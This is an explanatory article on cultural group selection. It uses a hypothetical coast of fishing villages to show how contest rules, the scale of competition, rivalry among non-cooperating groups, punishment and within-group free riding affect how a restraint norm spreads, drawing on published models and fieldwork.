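At a share of 10%, x rises by 0.030 under the Fermi rule with β = 1 and by 0.0031 under the locally normalised rule, a tenfold difference between coasts with identical villages and payoffs. The locally normalised figure is about half the 0.0063 from normalised group fitness, because the local rule divides by the sum of the two payoffs, which is roughly twice the average.

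Under each of these rules, p exceeds one half exactly when $\pi_A$ exceeds $\pi_N$, so none of them favours a norm whose groups earn less. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), for example, groups play a prisoner's dilemma against one another, and the payoffs determine which groups split and which die out. When any group can meet any other, cooperation disappears even without selection inside groups, because the less cooperative group always earns more. When groups contain both cooperators and free riders, the choice of rule can also affect how much cooperation survives in the long run.

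*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) compares payoff-based rules for contests between groups with a rule from an earlier simulation by Boyd and coauthors, in which a group's chance of winning depends on how many more cooperators it has than its rival. Under that rule, a village where everyone restrains their fishing would always defeat one where nobody does, even if raids had left the restrained village poorer. The rivalry loss $k_{AN}$ would therefore not affect contests between them. The rule makes sense if restraint goes with discipline in battle, but much less if poor villages can't afford boats.

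Some payoffs in Cooney's punishment model can be negative, so the Tullock contest there first subtracts the lowest payoff a group could have. Subtracting the lowest payoff on the coast, 9.5, raises A's chance of winning with γ = 1 from 0.52 to 0.72.

A model can also use one rule for conflict and another for imitation. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) placed 10,000 players on a grid as cooperators, defectors or fighters. A Tullock contest decided who won each fight and took the loser's stake, and the Fermi rule then decided who copied whom, based on accumulated wealth. Fighters produced nothing, but their presence let cooperation persist at temptations to defect that would otherwise have ended it. The players are individuals, so this is only indirect evidence about groups. Separating the two rules is still useful for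 the villages, because raids move fish between bays but change x only once the fish affect which villages grow or which ones others copy.

Copying also relies on the assumption that what benefits one village will benefit another. A village on a bare reef might adopt the rule because a village in a rich bay prospers with it, and end up worse off. Foster and colleagues prove that, in social dilemmas with unequal players, there is a limit to how often people cooperate if they choose what to do only by comparing players with one another. Cooperation can exceed that limit when each player weighs their own alternatives.

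### When group success buys nothing

Normalised group fitness assumes a village that earns more can produce more new villages. If every bay has room for exactly one village and nobody ever leaves, A's extra fish make its people better fed, but x does not change. Whether x changes depends on the scale of competition, meaning whether people ultimately compete with their neighbours or with the whole population.

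*Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* expresses this as a probability s that a person's success counts only against others in the same group. Applied to the villages, it changes what the payoff is divided by:

$$\text{group fitness} = \frac{\pi_A}{s\,\pi_A + (1-s)\,\bar{\pi}}.$$

When s is 0, output is proportional to productivity and normalised fitness is 1.063. When s is one half, fitness is 1.030 and adoption is about half as fast. When s is 1, the payoff cancels and fitness is 1 whatever the village earns. The rule's benefit then produces no growth, and raids don't reduce growth unless they destroy the village.

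The same quantity affects behaviour inside the group. In the model, a person's success is their share of the group's resource multiplied by what the group produces, and grabbing a larger share lowers production. Let r be the correlation between one member's behaviour and that of the group, so that r is 1 when all members act alike. If restraint runs from 0 to 1, the level that no individual can improve on is

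$$\text{restraint} = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}.$$

When r = 0.5, restraint is 0.5 if competition is global, 0.33 if s = 0.5, and zero if competition is entirely local. Frank derives an equivalent formula, with s = 1 − ε, by assuming that space or resources limit the group, so that only a fraction ε of the damage from internal competition reduces its output. When r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, restraint is 0.09.

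Griffin and colleagues' 2004 experiment with siderophore-producing bacteria supports the prediction. Over several days of growth and mixing, cooperation did better when the bacteria in a colony were closely related, and also when competition was global. They tested no intermediate scale of competition, so their results support the formula more at the two extremes of that scale than between them.

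Human groups, unlike bacteria, have a way around the limit. When the bay is full, A cannot found a second village, but people in the next bay can still see that A eats well and adopt its rule.

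## Why rivalry among non-cooperating groups can slow adoption

So far, villages without the fishing rule have left each other alone, with $k_{NN} = 0$. In practice, neighbours who race for the same fish are likely to cut nets and block channels. Such fights seem bound to help the rule, because they make the villages that lack it poorer. Suppose $k_{NN}$ rises to 2 while 10% of villages have the rule. Non-adopters then earn 8.15 instead of 9.95, adopters still earn 10.65, and the formula for Δx gives

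$$\Delta x = \frac{0.09 \times 2.5}{8.40} \approx 0.027,$$

compared with 0.0063 when non-adopters were at peace. The rule reaches half the coast in 9 steps instead of 24.

Fights among non-adopters also help the rule get started. When raids cost adopters 3, the rule needs a starting share of 29%. If non-adopters lose 0.5 to each other, that threshold drops to 17%, and if they lose more than 1, it disappears.

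These results assume that the other three entries of the matrix stay fixed and that villages multiply in proportion to what they earn. If either assumption fails, fierce rivalry among non-adopters can slow or stop the rule's spread. The calculations below use the same imaginary coast, with 10% of villages as adopters unless stated otherwise. They are worked examples, not results from published simulations, though published models and some fieldwork are relevant to them.

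### Fights that spill over onto adopters

Villages that fight over emptying bays have a reason to send their boats further, and the fullest bays belong to adopters. So $k_{AN}$ may rise along with $k_{NN}$. Suppose it rises by 1.2 for each unit. When non-adopters lose 2 to each other, adopters lose 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9 to raids. They earn 8.49, against 8.15 for the others, and

$$\Delta x = \frac{0.09 \times 0.34}{8.18} \approx 0.0037.$$

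Adoption is now slower than it was when the non-adopters were at peace, even though those villages are much poorer.

Fighting slows adoption only if it takes a larger proportion of what adopters earn than of what the others earn. Adopters start out 7% richer (10.65 against 9.95), so $k_{AN}$ must rise by more than 1.07 for each unit of $k_{NN}$. If it rose by 1, both sides would lose the same amount and adoption would speed up slightly, as it did in the bad years, with a step of 0.0077.

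At a rate of 1.2, severe enough fighting reverses adoption. When $k_{NN}$ exceeds 2.5, a lone adopter does worse than its neighbours. Above about 3.9, the rule declines even when a tenth of the coast has adopted it.

Patrols can keep rivalry among non-cooperating groups from slowing adoption. If each adopter pays 1 for patrols that hold the loss from raids at 1.5, adopters earn 9.65 and the step recovers to 0.016. Patrols are worthwhile as long as they cost each adopter less than 2.16.

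Fieldwork on the Tanzanian island of Pemba supports part of this account. Matt Clark of Imperial College London and Haji Hamad of Zanzibar's forest department surveyed 423 people in 43 communities that depend on mangrove forests. As Dunning reports in *Believing environmental damage is done by others*, people who saw a high risk of theft by neighbouring communities tended to prefer looser harvest limits for their own. Where borders seemed secure, communities limited their own harvests. The same team's computer simulation also suggests that harvesting rules can erode where communities have little control over who takes their resources. After the government created protected areas in 2015, some nearby communities made agreements to stop displaced tree-cutters from moving into their forests, the local equivalent of the patrols.

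The survey is good evidence that fear of raids is associated with weaker support for restraint. It is weaker evidence that fear causes the weaker support, because people whose forest is already degraded may both blame outsiders and see little left to protect. The survey also does not show that the suspected thieves come from communities that are fighting each other, which the spillover argument also requires.

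### Contests that change nothing

Fights among non-adopters can also slow the rule's spread, but unlike spillover, they do so without changing anyone's payoff. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, groups enter contests at a constant rate against randomly drawn opponents, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. A contest between two groups with the same make-up replaces the loser with an identical group, so the population does not change.

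On the coast, most contests are of this kind from the start. With 10% of villages as adopters, 81% of random pairs are two non-adopters and 1% are two adopters, which leaves 18% that can change x. Now suppose that non-adopters fight each other five times as readily, perhaps because their bays are the emptiest, and that the total number of contests is fixed. The share of contests between an adopter and a non-adopter falls to

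$$\frac{0.18}{0.01 + 0.18 + 5 \times 0.81} = \frac{0.18}{4.24} \approx 4\%.$$

Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the step falls from 0.030 to 0.0071, and the cooperative rule takes 18 steps instead of 6 to reach half the coast. Most of the delay comes at the beginning. When half the villages have the rule, the share of mixed contests falls from 50% to 25%, and when 90% have it, the share barely changes.

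Rivalry among non-adopters slows adoption only if the total number of contests is fixed. A fixed total makes sense if each village can mount only one expedition a season, so that raiding one neighbour rules out raiding another. If non-adopters fight each other in addition to their usual contests with adopters, the number of mixed contests stays the same and adoption is not delayed.

Real fights would also lower non-adopters' payoffs, which tends to speed up adoption. If they lose 2 in fights with each other and also fight five times as readily, the step under the Fermi rule is 0.018, which is larger than 0.0071 but still smaller than the original 0.030. Under the locally normalised rule the two effects nearly cancel, with a step of 0.0028 compared with 0.0031. So fighting need not speed up adoption even when it impoverishes non-adopters.

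Contests between non-adopting villages can delay adoption but cannot reverse it. Adopters still win 67% of the contests they take part in under the Fermi rule, and a rule that starts in one village has the same chance of eventually taking over the coast. The delay matters more if villagers can break the rule in secret, because it gives cheating more time to spread. In the model from *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022), cooperation dies out when competition among groups is too weak relative to competition within them.

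### When winners look worth copying

Some fights mainly move fish from one village to another. If half the non-adopters have each won 3 in such fights and the other half have each lost 3, the winners earn 12.95 and the losers 6.95, and the average is still 9.95. Because $k_{NN}$ records an average loss, it remains zero, and a model based on average payoffs would show no change. But the winners are now visibly richer than the adopters, which earn 10.65.

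Whether this affects adoption depends on how villages change type:

| Change in x in one step, from 10% | No transfers | Winners take 3 from losers |
|---|---|---|
| Villages multiply in proportion to payoff | +0.0063 | +0.0063 |
| Locally normalised rule | +0.0031 | +0.0051 |
| Globally normalised rule | +0.025 | +0.011 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | +0.030 | +0.0060 |
| Each village copies the richest of three | +0.171 | −0.025 |

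Under the Fermi rule, an adopter prevails over a losing non-adopter 98% of the time but over a winning one only 9% of the time. Its average chance falls from 67% without the transfers to 53%, because a larger lead over a poor village adds little to a chance that was already good. Under the locally normalised rule, a lead over a very poor village counts for more, so the transfers speed up adoption. Under the globally normalised rule, the transfers slow adoption by widening the spread of payoffs. The largest gap grows from 2.5 to 6, so a lead of 0.7 counts for less.

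Cooney found a similar sensitivity in the model of punishment. As punishment became stronger, the long-run average payoff changed direction under the globally normalised rule and the Tullock contest, but not under the Fermi or locally normalised rules. The effect of transfers is therefore hard to determine without knowing how real groups choose whom to copy.

Copying the richest is the worst case for the rule. A village that looks at n others adopts the rule only if none of them is a winning non-adopter and at least one is an adopter. This happens with probability

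$$0.55^n - 0.45^n.$$

If each village looks at two others, x stays at exactly 10%. If each looks at three, x falls to 7.5%, and if each looks at five, it falls to 3.2%. Looking at more villages lowers x because it makes a lucky raider easier to find. Without the transfers it would raise x, since no village would be richer than an adopter.

For rivalry to slow adoption, two conditions must hold. The transfers must exceed 0.7, or the winners will still be poorer than adopters, and people must mistake the winners' luck for the result of a good way of life. A village that copies a winner gives up restraint but doesn't acquire the winner's luck, so it can expect to earn 9.95 when adopters earn 10.65.

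People who judge villages over several seasons are less likely to be misled by luck, provided wins and losses are independent from one season to the next. Over nine seasons, only about a quarter of non-adopters look richer than an adopter, compared with half over one season. Copying the richest of three villages would then raise x, the share of adopters, to 16%. But if the same villages win every year, a longer record only makes those villages look better.

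### Rivals hardened by fighting each other

Villages that keep winning probably have better boats, braver crews or a better organised militia, and they can use these against adopters too. Fights among non-adopters can therefore leave survivors who are more dangerous to adopters, even after the fights end.

Suppose non-adopters go to war with each other, losing 2 each, and adoption speeds up as the simple matrix predicts. After four steps, 24% of villages have the rule. The war then ends, but its veterans now raid adopters, causing losses of 3 instead of 1.5. Adopters earn 9.73 and the others 9.88, so the rule dies out. If the war had lasted one more step, the share would have reached 29.5%, just above the tipping point of 28.6%, and the rule would have spread to every village. Without the war, the rule would also have spread, but more slowly.

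Non-adopters can harden without anyone learning from experience. Suppose half of them are good fighters, who inflict a loss of 3 on adopters, and the rest are poor fighters, who inflict none. The average loss is 1.5, as before. In each round, every non-adopter fights one other, the good fighters always win, and the losers take on the winners' ways. After one round 75% are good fighters, and after two rounds 94% are. The loss to adopters rises to 2.25 and then 2.81. Adoption stops when the loss reaches 2.28, so two rounds are enough to reverse it, even though none of the fights changes x directly. This is cultural group selection acting on skill at raiding instead of on the fishing rule.

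How quickly rivalry makes non-cooperating groups harder to defeat depends on what the victors gain. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* discusses a model in which altruists raise their group's chance of winning a battle and the victors completely repopulate the defeated group. If victors only take resources such as fish, poor fighters survive and the remaining groups become harder to defeat more slowly.

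Greater effort can have the same effect as greater skill. In Gavrilets's contest between groups, when members work together well, each one's effort is (1 + b)/(nc), where n is the size of the group, c the cost of a unit of effort and b the value of the prize to each member. With eight members and a cost of 1, raising b from 1 to 3 doubles each member's effort from 0.25 to 0.5. Suppose non-adopters get used to the higher effort while fighting each other over a valuable fishing ground, and adopters stay at the lower one. If the two then contest the ground and it is worth 6 per villager, adopters win 2 each instead of 3. That raises $k_{AN}$ to 2.5 and lowers $k_{NA}$ to −0.5, and the rule becomes less common unless the extra effort costs non-adopters more than 0.33 each in their fights with one another. Adopters could restore the even split only by working as hard as non-adopters.

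Conflict can also change which kind of cooperative group does well. Makowsky and Smaldino, in *The Evolution of Power and the Divergence of Cooperative Norms*, modelled groups that differ in how they distribute influence over dealings with other groups. Without raiding or warfare, the groups with the most cooperative members outcompete the rest. As conflict becomes more frequent, selection favours groups in which richer members have more influence. Ordinary members of these groups cooperate and produce the resources for war, while their leaders are selfish. Frequent conflict would work against a norm of sharing power equally, but not necessarily against a norm of restrained fishing, which might provide the resources for the boats. The model covers conflict between groups in general, so it does not isolate the effect of fighting among non-cooperators.

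### When cooperative groups mostly meet each other

Competition can also be wasted on contests between two cooperative groups, which don't spread the norm. This happens when groups compete mainly with their neighbours and cooperative groups are clustered. If ten of 100 villages around an island have adopted the norm and are scattered at random, about 18 of the 100 pairs of neighbours consist of an adopter and a non-adopter. If the ten sit in a row, only 2 pairs do. The row protects the adopters from raids, since eight of them border only other adopters. But if successful villages spread by taking over neighbouring ones, those eight can only take over villages that already have the norm.

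Biologists call the individual version of this problem the cancellation effect, which David Sloan Wilson and colleagues and P. D. Taylor described in 1992. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain it using neighbours who are also relatives. If one individual helps a neighbour, the neighbour's extra offspring take places that would have gone to the neighbour's own neighbours, who probably carry the same helping gene. When help and competition are equally local, the losses cancel the gains and costly help cannot evolve, however large the benefit.

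Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, showed that something similar happens between groups. In their model, groups of equal size are arranged in a ring. In each period, an individual replaces another member of its group, a whole group copies itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places. Free riders are more likely than cooperators to reproduce within a group, while groups with more cooperators are more likely to copy themselves. When competition is local, the copy replaces a neighbouring group. When it is global, every group is equally likely to die, and the groups between the dead group and the copied one shift to make room.

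They then calculated how large the benefit b to the group must be, relative to the cost c to the cooperator, for selection to favour cooperation. Suppose that a person is as likely to die through the replacement of the whole group as through competition inside it, and that there are many groups. Their conditions then simplify to

$$\text{global: } \frac{b}{c} > \frac{1 - r_0}{r_0}, \qquad \text{local: } \frac{b}{c} > \frac{1 - r_0}{r_0 - r_1}.$$

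$r_0$ is the relatedness between members of the same group and $r_1$ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups, both measured against the population average. If $r_0$ is 0.1, the benefit must be more than 9 times the cost for cooperation to spread under global competition. If $r_0$ is still 0.1 and $r_1$ is 0.05, it must be more than 18 times the cost under local competition.

Local competition also tends to raise $r_0$, which helps cooperation, so this comparison is a little too simple. Even so, Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that the requirement is always higher under local competition when there are more than three groups. The formulas assume that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, but simulations with stronger selection showed a similar difference.

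If nobody migrates, almost every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of free riders. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out in their supporting information that local and global competition then differ only in speed, not in the chance that cooperation takes over. The same applies to the villages around the island as long as everyone follows their own village's custom. Clustering then delays the rule, just as fights among non-adopters do when they use up the contests. If people move between villages and bring their habits with them, clustering can make the rule fail where it would otherwise have spread.

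Competition between groups is probably local in most cases. The Shilluk, who live in a line of settlements along the west bank of the Nile, feud mostly with their immediate neighbours, and the Enga of Papua New Guinea have fought their wars within their own ethnic group. Field researchers commonly measure only the share of variation between people that lies between groups ($F_{ST}$) and apply the condition for global competition to it. With an $F_{ST}$ of 0.1, they would conclude that a benefit-to-cost ratio just above 9 is enough, when the true requirement could be twice that. Akdeniz and van Veelen recommend that researchers also record the make-up of neighbouring groups. They still say local competition makes costly cooperation "harder, but not impossible", so it does not rule out group selection.

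Neither their model nor Makowsky and Smaldino's varies how fiercely non-cooperating groups fight each other while holding everything else constant. The models support the mechanisms, but not the sizes of the delays calculated above.

### Telling the causes apart

Someone with yearly records of each village's catch, its raids and its rules could work out why adoption had slowed. The records should look different under each explanation:

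| Cause of the slowdown | Adopters' earnings | Contests between adopters and non-adopters | If non-adopters make peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights spill over | Fall by a larger proportion than non-adopters' earnings | Raids on adopters cost more | Adoption recovers at once |
| Fights use up contests | Stay the same | Become rarer, but adopters win as often | Adoption recovers at once |
| Winners attract imitators | Stay the same | Adopters copy recent winners | Adoption recovers once the winners' riches are gone |
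| Survivors become hardened | Fall as raiders improve | Adopters lose more often, mainly to veterans | Adoption stays slow |

Average payoffs alone would not reveal two of these causes. Testing whether fights among non-adopters use up contests requires data on which groups fight each other. Testing whether winners attract imitators requires data on how much earnings vary among non-adopters, and on whether the villages that dropped the rule had recently seen a neighbour win a raid.

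Spillover and hardening are harder to tell apart because both make adopters poorer. The best guide is timing, since damage from spillover should rise and fall with the fighting among non-adopters, whereas hardened raiders stay dangerous after it ends. If hardening is at work, villages with a long history of war should also do more damage than villages that have fought little. A truce among non-adopters would be the most informative event, especially if their boats kept raiding adopters afterwards, which would point to hardening.

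Researchers cannot make this distinction from a survey at a single time, like the one on Pemba. Such a survey can show that communities with a greater fear of theft want looser limits, but not whether the fear or the loose limits came first, or whether the fear would fade if the neighbours stopped fighting. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same communities for years, recording conflicts among the neighbours as well as conflicts with them.

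## When the norm loses ground inside groups

The fishing rule can also die out without any raids, because villagers who profess it can cheat. The calculations so far excluded cheating by treating every village as uniform. Now let z be the share of a village's members who keep the rule, from 0 to 1. Keeping the rule still lowers a villager's payoff by 3. A full bay adds 5 to every villager's payoff if everyone keeps the rule, and 5z if only some do. A villager who keeps the rule therefore earns 7 + 5z, a free rider earns 10 + 5z, and the village average is 10 + 2z.

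As in the public goods game, the norm becomes less common inside every mixed village, because free riders earn 3 more than neighbours who follow it. It spreads when richer villages replace poorer ones, because a village where everyone follows the norm earns 2 more per head than one where nobody does.

### One equation for both levels

Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, combine the two processes in a two-level replicator equation. It follows f(t, z), the density of groups that have a share z of cooperators at time t:

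$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\Big[z(1-z)\,a(z)\,f\Big]}_{\text{drift inside groups}} + \underbrace{\lambda f\,\Big[G(z) - \bar{G}\Big]}_{\text{replacement among groups}}$$

Here a(z), which is 3 on the coast, is a free rider's advantage over a cooperator in the same group. G(z) is the group's average payoff, 10 + 2z, and $\bar{G}$ is the average of G over all groups.

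The drift term moves groups towards z = 0 without creating or removing any. Each group follows the ordinary replicator equation, $dz/dt = -z(1-z)\,a(z)$. In a village where 99% of members initially follow the norm, that share takes about 1.5 units of time to fall to one half, and another 1.5 to fall to 1%. Free riding spreads slowly at first because there are few free riders to copy.

Under the replacement term, groups with above-average payoffs multiply and those with below-average payoffs become fewer. Each new copy replaces a randomly chosen group. The parameter λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. It rises with how often groups replace one another and how much their payoffs affect which group replaces which, and it falls as payoffs matter more to competition within groups.

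Groups spend most of their time close to z = 0 or z = 1, where z(1 − z) is small, so the outcome depends mainly on what happens at the two ends. Groups of free riders multiply at the rate λG(0). Groups close to full cooperation multiply at the rate λG(1), but they lose members of their class at the rate θa(1) as cheating creeps in. Cooperation survives if

$$\lambda G(1) - \theta a(1) > \lambda G(0), \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > \lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,a(1)}{G(1) - G(0)}.$$

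The number θ measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. If θ is 1, as when groups start spread evenly over all values of z, 10% of groups lie within 0.1 of full cooperation. If θ is 2, only 1% do.

On the coast with θ = 1, the threshold for λ is 1.5. If λ is 1, the rule disappears from every village. If λ is 3, the coast settles into a steady state in which villages of every composition are equally common, half the villagers keep the rule, and the average payoff is 11. If λ is 6, three quarters keep it and the average is 11.5. If θ were 3, the threshold would be 4.5, and of these three coasts, the rule would survive only on the one with λ = 6.

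Raids raise the threshold because they shrink the benefit of cooperating. Suppose raiders take 1 from each villager where everyone keeps the rule, and proportionally less where only a share z does. The village average becomes 10 + z and the threshold doubles to 3. The rule would survive these raids if villages were uniform, since adopters would still earn 11 against 10. But if villagers can cheat and λ is 2, the raids wipe out the rule because λ is now below the threshold. If raiders took 2 or more, the rule would die out however strong group competition was.

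The formula's threshold is sensitive to the few groups that start with the most cooperation. If some groups start with no free riders, the threshold is zero, because the equation has no migration or mutation to introduce them. If no group starts above 90% cooperation, cooperation eventually falls to zero in every group, however strong the competition. Real groups are unlikely to match either case exactly, so the formula's implications about costs and benefits are more reliable than any particular value of the threshold.

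Cooney and Mori also let groups differ in their internal arrangements, and show that the type with the highest long-run growth rate can take over. Suppose some villages pay 0.5 per head for wardens, who cut the free rider's advantage from 3 to 1. With θ = 1, their growth rate is 11.5λ − 1, against 12λ − 3 for cooperative villages without wardens. Villages with wardens win if λ is between about 0.67 and 4. Above 4, competition between villages is strong enough to hold cheating in check without wardens, so the villages that don't pay for them win. Below 0.67, nobody keeps the rule.

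### Why unlimited group competition can fall short

On the coast, stronger group competition brings cooperation as close to 100% as one likes. This fails when a group does best with some free riders in it, which can happen if the benefits of cooperation level off. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* contains an example in which the average payoff is

$$G(z) = 1 + 1.5z - z^2.$$

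A group earns the most, 1.5625, when 75% of its members cooperate. In simulations where groups fought in pairs under the Fermi rule, cooperation appeared once λ passed about 4.3. It rose with λ but levelled off at 50%, below the 75% that maximizes a group's earnings.

The population's average payoff cannot stay above 1.5, which is what a fully cooperative group earns. The share of cooperators falls in every group with even one free rider. A group with 75% cooperators will therefore drop below that level, and only groups that started closer to full cooperation can take its place. If the average payoff rose above 1.5, the groups nearest full cooperation would earn less than average and die out, eventually leaving no groups to replace those that fall below 75%.

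As the share of a group following the norm, z, falls from 100%, the group multiplies while it earns more than 1.5. Its payoff falls back to 1.5 at z = 0.5, and below that, richer groups replace it. With very strong competition between groups, groups therefore concentrate at 50%. Cooney and colleagues call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection.

Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, proved that the shortfall occurs in the two-level equation whenever the best group in a two-strategy social dilemma is a mixed one. For contests between pairs of groups, the evidence consists of partial proofs and simulations, and the threshold formula is a conjecture. In this example, groups' payoff is only 4% below the best possible, though the shortfall in cooperation looks large. The loss is larger in games where a mixed group does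 much better than a fully cooperative one.

Cooperation can sustain itself inside a group once enough members cooperate. With such a tipping point, any group competition, however weak, eventually produces full cooperation, provided that some groups start above the tipping point and fully cooperative groups are the most successful. Norms backed by punishment often have such a tipping point.

### A simple rule for finite groups

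The two-level equation describes infinitely many groups of infinite size. In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak studied a finite population with m groups of at most n members. Each cooperator pays a cost c to give others a benefit b. People reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring join the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and a random other group dies out. Groups whose members have higher payoffs grow faster and so split more often.

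If payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, splits are rare, groups are large and numerous, and nobody migrates, selection favours a single cooperator in a population of defectors when

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}.$$

The benefit must exceed 1.2 times the cost with 50 groups of 10 members, and 6 times the cost with 10 groups of 50. The condition is easier to understand as m(b − c) > nc, where m is the number of groups, n is the group size, b is the benefit and c is the cost. The gain to a cooperative group matters more when there are more rival groups to replace, and the cost to a cooperator matters more when there are more free riders to compete with.

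In the village example, b is 5 and c is 3, a ratio of 1.67. The rule would therefore have an advantage on a coast with 100 villages of 50 people, where the required ratio is 1.5, but not on one with 100 villages of 100 people, where it is 2.

"Favours" here means only that the cooperator's descendants are more likely to take over than those of someone whose behaviour made no difference, whose chance in a population of 5,000 is 1 in 5,000. Migration also raises the requirement by the ratio of the migration rate to the probability of splitting. If the two are equal, the requirement on the coast with villages of 50 rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and the rule loses its advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that the model, like most others of group selection, lets every group compete equally with every other, an assumption they dropped when they arranged groups in a ring.

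### Adding people who punish

In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson published a simulation in which cooperators can punish defectors. Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 11* rebuilds it step by step. The simulation has 128 groups and three types of people. Contributors cooperate, defectors do not, and punishers cooperate and also punish anyone in their group who fails to. At the start, one group consists entirely of punishers and the other 127 entirely of defectors.

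Each round has five stages:

1. Everyone starts with a payoff of 1. Contributors and punishers pay 0.2 to cooperate, but 2% of the time they fail to by mistake.
2. Each punisher fines every person in the group who did not cooperate. In a group of n people, a fine costs its target 0.8/n and the punisher 0.2/n.
3. Each person looks at one other person, usually from the same group but 1% of the time from another, and is more likely to copy someone with a higher payoff.
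4. Groups pair off at random, and each pair fights with probability 0.015. A group's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between the two groups' shares of defectors. The losing group becomes a copy of the winner.
5. Each person has a 1% chance of switching to another type at random.

In a group of four with two punishers, a contributor and a defector, where nobody makes a mistake, the defector ends the round with 0.6, the punishers with 0.75 each, and the contributor with 0.8. Punishment makes defecting the worst choice, but the contributor does best by leaving the punishing to others. In a group of two contributors and two defectors, nobody punishes, and the defectors earn 1 each while the contributors earn 0.8.

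In this simulation, cooperation helps a group only in contests, where the number of cooperators matters and wealth does not. A group of contributors is poorer than a group of defectors. The group with two punishers, one contributor and one defector would win 87.5% of its contests against a group of defectors.

Single runs of the tutorial's code, averaged over the second half of 2,000 rounds, gave these results:

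| Group size | What changed | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | 0.84 |
| 32 | Nothing | 0.70 |
| 32 | No punishment | 0.10 |
| 32 | No contests | 0.16 |
| 32 | People look outside their group 5% of the time | 0.42 |

With punishment in place, cooperation fell as groups grew larger and rose when contests were more frequent. When the contest rate was doubled to 0.03, cooperation survived even in groups of 64, the largest in the tutorial. The original paper averaged ten runs for each setting and found similar results in groups of up to 256. The exact figures from single runs mean little, but the gap between 0.70 and the results of the two runs that each lack one ingredient is too large to be due to chance alone.

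Punishment helps so much because punishers lose little when defection is rare, whereas contributors always earn 0.2 less than unpunished defectors, however many people cooperate. In a group where everyone means to cooperate and only 2% defect by mistake, punishing lowers a punisher's payoff by about 0.004 a round, a fiftieth of what contributing takes away. Contributors who don't punish therefore replace punishers very slowly. Defectors can return only after punishers fall below about a quarter of the group, because above that level the fines exceed the 0.2 that defectors save. The decline is slow enough for contests between groups to replace most of the groups that reach this point.

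### Punishment in the two-level equation

Cooney's 2024 model puts the same three types into equations, with one difference: cooperation now produces a benefit b for others. Cooperators pay c, punishers also pay a fixed cost q for being ready to punish, and p is the punishment that a defector suffers in a group full of punishers. A group of punishers can resist defectors if

$$p > c + q.$$

If punishment is weaker than this, punishers need group competition to survive. With only punishers and defectors, the threshold from the two-level equation becomes

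$$\lambda^* = \frac{\theta\,(c + q - p)}{b - c - q}.$$

With b = 2, c = 1, q = 0.2 and θ = 1, cooperators who never punish need λ above 1. Punishers who impose a punishment of 0.8 need λ above only 0.5, and a punishment of more than 1.2 creates a tipping point, so that any amount of group competition is enough. With a punishment of only 0.1, the threshold is about 1.4. Punishment this weak is worse than none, because it lowers the group's payoff but barely affects free riders.

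In both the equations and the simulation, punishment and group competition can together sustain cooperation when neither could do so alone, and punishment is harder to sustain when it has a fixed cost. In the equations, contributors who bear no fixed cost displace punishers even after the last defector has gone, and defectors can then return. If punishers incur a cost only when they punish, a group without defectors is under no pressure to change. With a cost of cooperation of 1 and a punishment of 2.5, such a group can hold off defectors as long as no more than 60% of its members contribute without punishing.

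The differences between the two approaches come mostly from how groups win contests. Suppose the benefit is 2, cooperating costs 1, there is no fixed cost, and each act of punishment costs the punisher 0.2 and the defector 1.5. A group with 20% punishers is slightly poorer than a group of defectors, because the fines and the cost of imposing them outweigh the benefits of cooperation. This group will usually lose if richer groups tend to win, but it wins 60% of the time under the rule that Boyd and coauthors used. Punishers need to make up 41% of the group before it becomes richer than a group of defectors, and 71% before they earn more than the defectors in their own group.

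With payoff-based contests, raising the cost of each act of punishing could increase the long-run share of punishers while lowering the average payoff, a result that did not appear in the simulation. One reason is that the long-run payoff depends heavily on what a group of punishers earns when nobody needs punishing, and the cost of each act does not affect that. If punishing becomes more costly, a mixed group needs more punishers to earn nearly as much as before. A high share of people enforcing a norm therefore does not always mean that the norm is serving the group well.

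### People who follow the majority when nobody is looking

Punishment works only on people who get caught. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) simulated groups in which about half of all actions went unseen. Members who cooperated bore a cost to produce a shared benefit, and anyone seen defecting lost their share of it. Each person knew the chance of being seen in a given round. If the cost is 1 and a share is worth 2, a purely calculating person cooperates only when that chance is at least 50%.

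At the start, 2% of people were norm internalisers. They gradually became willing to cooperate whatever the chance of being seen, as long as most of their group cooperated. If most of the group defected, they went back to calculating whether to cooperate. In the Gavrilets and Richerson model described earlier, the modeller sets how much value cooperating has under the norm. Here the norm is whatever the majority does, so people can also internalise a norm of defecting. For comparison, other runs replaced the internalisers with people who always cooperated.

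In one version of the model, 60 groups of 35 people fought in pairs, and richer groups were more likely to win. In the other, groups foraged on a grid, and successful groups founded new ones on neighbouring squares. Internalisers made a difference when the benefit of cooperating was about 3 to 3.5 times the cost. At lower benefits cooperation failed with or without them, and at higher benefits it spread either way. In most of the cases where they made a difference, they at least doubled cooperation above the 5% that came from mistakes.

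Internalisers never became a majority. Where they had the largest effect, they made up only about 10% of the population, and most of the extra cooperation came from other people. Groups with more internalisers moved towards extremes but did not cooperate more on average. Suppose one group has 40% cooperators and another has 60%. Only 4% of the variation in behaviour is between the groups. If the groups move to 0% and 100%, all of the variation is between them, so competition between groups has far more variation to act on.

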